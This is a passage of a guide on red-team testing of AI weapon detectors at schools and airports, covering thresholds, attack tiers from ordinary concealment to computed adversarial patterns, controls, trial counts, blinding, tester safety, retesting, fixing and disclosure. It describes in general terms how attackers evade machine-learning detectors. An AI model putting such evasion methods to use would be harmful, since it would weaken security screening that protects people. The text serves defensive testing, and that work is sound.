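Before the first trial, the testers record the software version, the operating threshold or sensitivity setting, and any other option that affects alarms, and they keep these fixed until the last trial is over. The threshold or sensitivity should match what the site uses on its busiest morning, because staff feel the most pressure to turn the sensitivity down then.

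If the vendor lets testers export confidence scores, one set of trials can show both error rates at every threshold. This helps in choosing a setting later, but it also lets a vendor pick the most flattering threshold after seeing the results. Testers should therefore write down the threshold and pass marks beforehand.

Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use. The site has to set its own limits for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Staffing usually determines the false-alarm limit. If 1,000 students arrive each morning and the guards can search 60 without causing long queues, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 6%. A detector fails the test if it meets the miss-rate limit only at a setting that stops 200 students.

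### Choosing what to try

The attacks should run from the simplest to the most demanding:

1. Ordinary clutter, with no attempt to hide the weapon
2. Improvised concealment that experienced testers chose in advance
3. Improvised concealment with feedback, in which the testers may change their approach after each alarm
4. Patterns or objects transferred from a laboratory's own models
5. Adaptive attacks

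A study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, described by Vassilev and colleagues, supports starting with the simple methods. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, with no computation against the model. But the sample excluded every page that the detector had confidently passed as harmless, so it would have missed the most successful attacks. The study therefore shows that simple methods are common but provides little evidence of how rare sophisticated ones are.

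In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people who wore masks or showed pictures of somebody else. This count, too, includes only the attempts that the service noticed.

Testers still need to try the computed attacks, because defences that look strong against known attacks often fail against new ones. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that bypassed 13 published defences with attacks designed for each, and another that evaded 10 methods for detecting altered inputs. If a product combines two sensors, testers should also attack both at once. Vassilev and colleagues warn that combining kinds of data doesn't by itself make a model robust, even when the attacker alters only one kind.

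In tests with feedback, where the tester changes the approach after every alarm, the attempts are not repeats of one trial, so dividing misses by attempts gives a figure with no clear meaning. It is better to give several teams the same number of attempts and report how many teams got through and how soon. If a team finds a method that works, testers should measure its miss rate in fresh trials. Using the attempts that led to the discovery would exaggerate the rate, because the team stopped on a success.

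### From image files to the working checkpoint

Tests on image files come first because they are cheap and repeatable. A laboratory can run thousands of altered images through the software overnight and find out which kinds of weapon or background cause errors. An attack that fails in these tests, even with full knowledge of the model, probably isn't worth building.

Buyers shouldn't choose a product based on digital results, because those results did not predict which detector the car camouflage would affect most outdoors. Every shortlisted product should go on to the physical tests. Tests of walk-through scanners have to start with real objects unless the vendor can replay recorded signals.

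In the physical tests, the object passes the same model of camera or scanner that the site uses, with the site's own lighting, distances and typical belongings. Staff are not involved at this stage. For each trial, the testers save the image or signal, the highest score for the weapon, and whether the alarm sounded, so that they can trace the cause of each miss.

In the last stage, which includes the staff, testers record the alarm and the final outcome separately to distinguish a weak detector from poor searches. They also note how long each response took.

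Few sites can do all of this alone. A laboratory could test each version of a product against computed attacks once for all its customers, while each site tests the product against ordinary clutter and improvised concealment, and tests its own staff.

### Controls

Every test of an attack needs at least three comparisons at the same threshold: the weapon with nothing added, the same weapon with an unoptimised pattern or object of the same size in the same position, and ordinary harmless traffic. The table shows invented results for a test of a computed pattern on a camera system.

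| What the testers presented | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon with nothing added | 200 | 8 misses (4%) |
| Weapon with an unoptimised pattern | 200 | 18 misses (9%) |
| Weapon with the computed pattern | 200 | 42 misses (21%) |
| Harmless traffic | 1,000 | 60 alarms (6%) |

The detector misses 4% of weapons without any pattern, and covering part of the weapon with any pattern adds five percentage points. Using a computed pattern adds a further 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 19. Without the controls, a reader would attribute the full 21% miss rate to the computed pattern.

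The measure in the last row identifies a detector that does well only by raising an alarm at almost everything. Testers should repeat this measurement, along with the miss rate, after any change to the software. Vassilev and colleagues recommend evaluating accuracy and robustness together, because improving one often worsens the other. If a new version misses fewer weapons under attack but stops twice as many harmless people, the site has to decide which change matters more.

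Another control is to test the computed pattern or object with no weapon present. The adversarial objects in the X-ray experiments caused many false boxes, and a strange object may set off an alarm by itself. If it does, some of the alarms in the attack trials were not caused by the weapon, and an attacker who found a less conspicuous object might get through more often than in the trials.

The trials should run in random order, with the conditions mixed on the same day to spread influences such as the weather evenly across them. The outdoor car test did not mix its conditions within a day.

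### How many trials

Suppose that the site wants to show that the miss rate is below some limit *p*. If the true rate were exactly *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a single miss would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers need enough trials to make that chance 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a limit of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the test needs 59 independent trials. If there are no misses, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. The two-sided interval used earlier requires 72 trials because it also guards against overestimating the miss rate, which does not matter for a pass mark. A limit of 10% needs 29 trials, and a limit of 1% needs 299.

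A test that allows no misses will often fail good detectors. The table compares three test plans under which a detector with a true miss rate of 5% has only about a 5% chance of passing.

| Trials | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 2% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% |

If a 59-trial test allows no misses, a detector that misses only 1% of weapons would fail it almost half the time. Testers have to choose a plan before they start, because adding trials after a miss until the result looks acceptable makes it easier for a bad detector to pass.

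The calculation also assumes independent trials. If testers carry each of six knives through the scanner ten times, the ten passes with one knife tend to give the same result. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per item and *ρ* measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 60 passes carry about as much information as 16 independent trials, and zero misses would support only a claim that the miss rate is below about 17%. Using more knives, bags and testers improves the estimate more than repeating the same pass.

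Comparing two conditions takes many more trials than checking one against a limit. If the miss rate is 10% with an unoptimised pattern and 20% with a computed one, a test needs about 200 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pairing the trials, so that each bag goes through once in each condition, usually reduces the number.

Harmless traffic is easier to collect. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 ordinary entries, which a large school has in a day or two.

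### Why a pooled rate misleads

Suppose a site tests five conditions with 59 trials each. At one trial a minute, the 295 trials take about five hours. Four conditions produce no misses, and the fifth produces ten.

| | Misses | Trials | Miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four clean conditions | 0 | 59 | 0% | 0% to 6% |
| The fifth condition | 10 | 59 | 17% | 8% to 29% |
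| All five pooled | 10 | 295 | 3.4% | 2% to 6% |

The pooled miss rate would pass a limit of 5%, even though the detector misses about one weapon in six in the fifth condition. The pooled confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem either, because it lies entirely below the interval for that condition. An attacker who knows about the fifth condition will use it, so good detection in the other four won't protect the site. The averaged score in the public report on Evolv Express obscured the scanner's trouble with large knives in the same way.

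A report should therefore give the count, the rate and the interval for each condition, and state the worst one prominently.

When a test covers many conditions, the worst result will look bad partly by chance. Ten misses in one condition and none in the others is far too large a gap to be luck, but if the gap is only two misses, the testers should repeat that condition before drawing conclusions.

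A site may decide that the detector passes only if it has no misses in any of the five conditions. This rule is safe, because a detector with a true miss rate of 5% or more in any condition has at most a 5% chance of passing. But it is also very strict. A detector that misses 1% of weapons in every condition has only about a 5% chance of completing all 295 trials without a miss. A site that wants good products to have a fair chance of passing should use a larger test that allows a few misses in each condition.

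### Independence, withheld items and blinding

The testers should choose the items, write the criteria and control the text of the report. The vendor can check beforehand that the equipment works and comment afterwards in a separate statement. The vendor may have to pay for the test, and if it does, the report should say so and give the amount.

The vendor should not see the full set of test items, because it could then tune the software to them, perhaps unintentionally, by adding similar examples to its training data. One option is to keep one set that stays the same from year to year, so that results are comparable, and another that changes each time. If the detector does much better on the fixed set than on the changing one, it has probably been tuned to the fixed set.

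Blinding has to cover several people. Zenko's rules for red-team tests include making them independent, unannounced and similar to what a motivated adversary would do. The guards therefore shouldn't know when a test is taking place, and the testers and their bags should vary. Where possible, the person carrying the bag shouldn't know what is in it, because a nervous tester can give a test away. Whoever later judges whether an alarm was correct shouldn't know which condition the trial belonged to.

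GAO recommended that TSA document its reasons for choosing each covert-test scenario, including how it weighed threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. A small site can do the same on one page. The record lets a later reader judge whether the testers picked likely attacks, easy ones or only those they expected to succeed.

### Testing without hurting anyone

Police officers drew their guns on a teenager after a detector wrongly flagged a bag of crisps as a weapon. A tester holding a realistic replica near a school could be in greater danger, so tests must be no more covert than safety allows.

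Test weapons should be inert, meaning impossible to fire or detonate. They must still produce the same signal as real weapons, or the results will not apply to real weapons. A laboratory with the necessary licences can check this by comparing the two. Testers should count the items before and after each session so that none is left behind in a school or an airport.

The site needs written legal authority before anyone carries a test item. Bringing even a replica into a school or an airport may be an offence, and the building owner's consent may not be enough. Each tester should carry a letter naming a contact who can confirm the test at once, and everyone involved should know a word that stops the test.

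The organisers have to tell the police in advance, including whoever dispatches officers, as in TSA's covert tests. This compromises blinding only if the warning reaches the people being tested, so the organisers should tell as few people as safety allows and record who knew.

If armed officers work on the site, nobody should openly carry a realistic gun past them unannounced. The site can test the camera software in an empty building after informing everybody, and test the remote reviewers separately by inserting recorded clips among their normal alerts. During such a test, a supervisor has to block any message that would send the police to the site.

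Schools should also keep students out of the tests. Students haven't agreed to take part, and a lockdown frightens them even when the gun is fake.

### When to test again

A result applies to one version of the software, at one setting, on one site. The programme should list in advance the changes that make a new test necessary:

- a new version of the software or a change of sensitivity
- a new scanner, camera or camera position
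- a change in lighting, layout or what people usually carry
- a newly published attack on a similar product

Vendors may compress a model so that it can run on a small device, such as a processor inside a camera, and this change is easy to overlook. They often do this by quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision, typically 8 bits instead of 32. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the lost precision can make a model more vulnerable to attack. A laboratory result for the full model may therefore not hold for the compressed one, even if the vendor sells both under the same name.

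Some changes don't need the whole programme. The site can keep the images and signals from earlier trials and run them through each new version of the detector. Because both versions receive identical inputs, even a small rise in misses is easy to spot. Reusing old data doesn't reveal new weaknesses or problems with a new sensor, so the site still needs regular physical tests.

### Making sure that somebody fixes the problem

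Each finding needs a named owner, a deadline and a new test after the fix. Without these, weaknesses can go unresolved, as happened in the airport programme. GAO recommended in 2008 that TSA consider every recommendation from its covert tests and record why it did or didn't act. A decade later, TSA's new process had formally resolved none of the weaknesses submitted to it.

A deadline is easy to ignore unless the case passes to more senior officials when its owner misses it. In 2019 GAO also asked for a procedure to do this. The department agreed to set time frames, and GAO reported that the department had revised the process to include them for key steps, such as assigning an owner.

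The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4126* (2025), or ARMS Act, is a bill that would set legal deadlines for TSA to address weaknesses. TSA would have 90 days to analyse the cause of a weakness and another 150 to decide whether to fix it. If it decided against a fix, it would have to document why. Otherwise, it would have to set a completion date and, where applicable, test again within 180 days of finishing. Congress Docket's *ARMS Act* (2025), which tracks the bill, shows no action since its referral to a subcommittee in June 2025.

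Even under the bill, TSA could take 240 days to decide whether to act, and the bill sets no deadline for the repair. That may suit a national agency that has to change equipment at hundreds of airports. A school that learns its scanner misses a common kind of knife can change a setting or add bag searches the same week, then work on a lasting solution.

### What to publish and what to restrict

Buyers and the public need results they can interpret, but an attacker should learn as little as possible about how to repeat a successful attack. Most results can be separated into information that buyers and the public need and information that would help an attacker.

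| Publish | Restrict |
|---|---|
| Product, software version and sensitivity level | Exact items and how testers hid them |
| Trials, misses and interval for each condition, under neutral labels | What each label stands for, where that would help an attacker |
| The worst condition's miss rate | The method that produced it |
| False-alarm rate at the same threshold | Individual scores and images |
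| Who paid, chose the items and edited the report | Computed patterns, object designs and attack code |
| What the test left out | Unrepaired weaknesses at a named site |

The ARMS Act, a bill, would have TSA publish the number of covert tests at the largest airports and the overall pass and failure rates across all locations and scenarios. The public summary would leave out scenario details, methods and results for individual airports. With only a pooled rate, the public could see a 3.4% failure rate when the rate for one scenario was 17%. TSA could instead publish results for each scenario under neutral labels, such as "scenario A" to "scenario E", without revealing what any of them involved.

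A broad category, such as large knives, is usually safe to name.

The restricted part has to reach everyone who can repair the weakness, normally the vendor's engineers, the person responsible for security at the site, and any regulator. An outside auditor should also have access, so that the vendor or agency isn't the only judge of its own repair. The department kept a key finding of the 2025 airport audit from TSA's leaders. Sharing it beyond a short list required the secretary's written permission, according to CBS News, and the inspector general's requests to lift the limits went unanswered. A restriction should therefore have an expiry date, and extending it should require a written reason.

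Other customers with the same product need at least a warning that covers which versions and settings are affected and what they can do in the meantime. It doesn't have to include the method.

### Whether to publish attack research

The main argument for publishing attacks is that defences otherwise go untested. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of researchers publishing defences they had tested against weak attacks, which others later broke. Buyers would have had no reason to doubt those defences if the attacks that broke them had stayed secret. Publication also lets other teams check claims, which is badly needed for baggage detectors because the evidence on adversarial objects comes from one team. It also puts pressure on vendors, who may have little reason to fix a weakness that no customer has heard of.

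The argument against publishing working designs is that attackers read papers too, and weapon detectors are slow to repair. A software company can send out a correction within days, while a scanner may run for years on a version that the site is reluctant to change. Nobody can withdraw a design once it has circulated. People can also use tools in ways their makers didn't intend. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of published software that helps artists stop AI developers from training on their pictures, but that others could use to corrupt training data on a large scale.

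The harm from publishing this research depends on whether attackers would use it. There is no public sign that anyone has used a computed attack on a weapon detector in service, and ordinary concealment is much easier. This suggests that past papers have done little harm. It also weakens the case for publishing in full, because a site that hasn't yet dealt with ordinary concealment gains little from detailed instructions for a rarer attack.

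Researchers can narrow the disagreement by publishing their results without the pattern, the object's design or the code. A paper can still report how far the miss rate rose, under which conditions and against which controls, and which defences failed. Other laboratories can obtain the withheld material on request after showing who they are. This makes independent checks slower, and somebody has to decide who qualifies. Vendors shouldn't make that decision alone, since they have an interest in refusing their critics.

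Security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Scanner vendors may need longer, but the period should have a fixed end, or a vendor can delay publication by delaying the repair. Researchers could also routinely warn providers and users, as the X-Adv team did.

Official laboratories face the same choice when they collect attack methods. When the TSL asked companies for ways to find weaknesses in detection software, it told them it would treat everything they sent as public knowledge. That policy is convenient for general methods of analysis, but a laboratory needs a confidential channel for working attacks on detectors in service. Without one, the people who find such attacks will either keep them to themselves or publish them before anyone can act.
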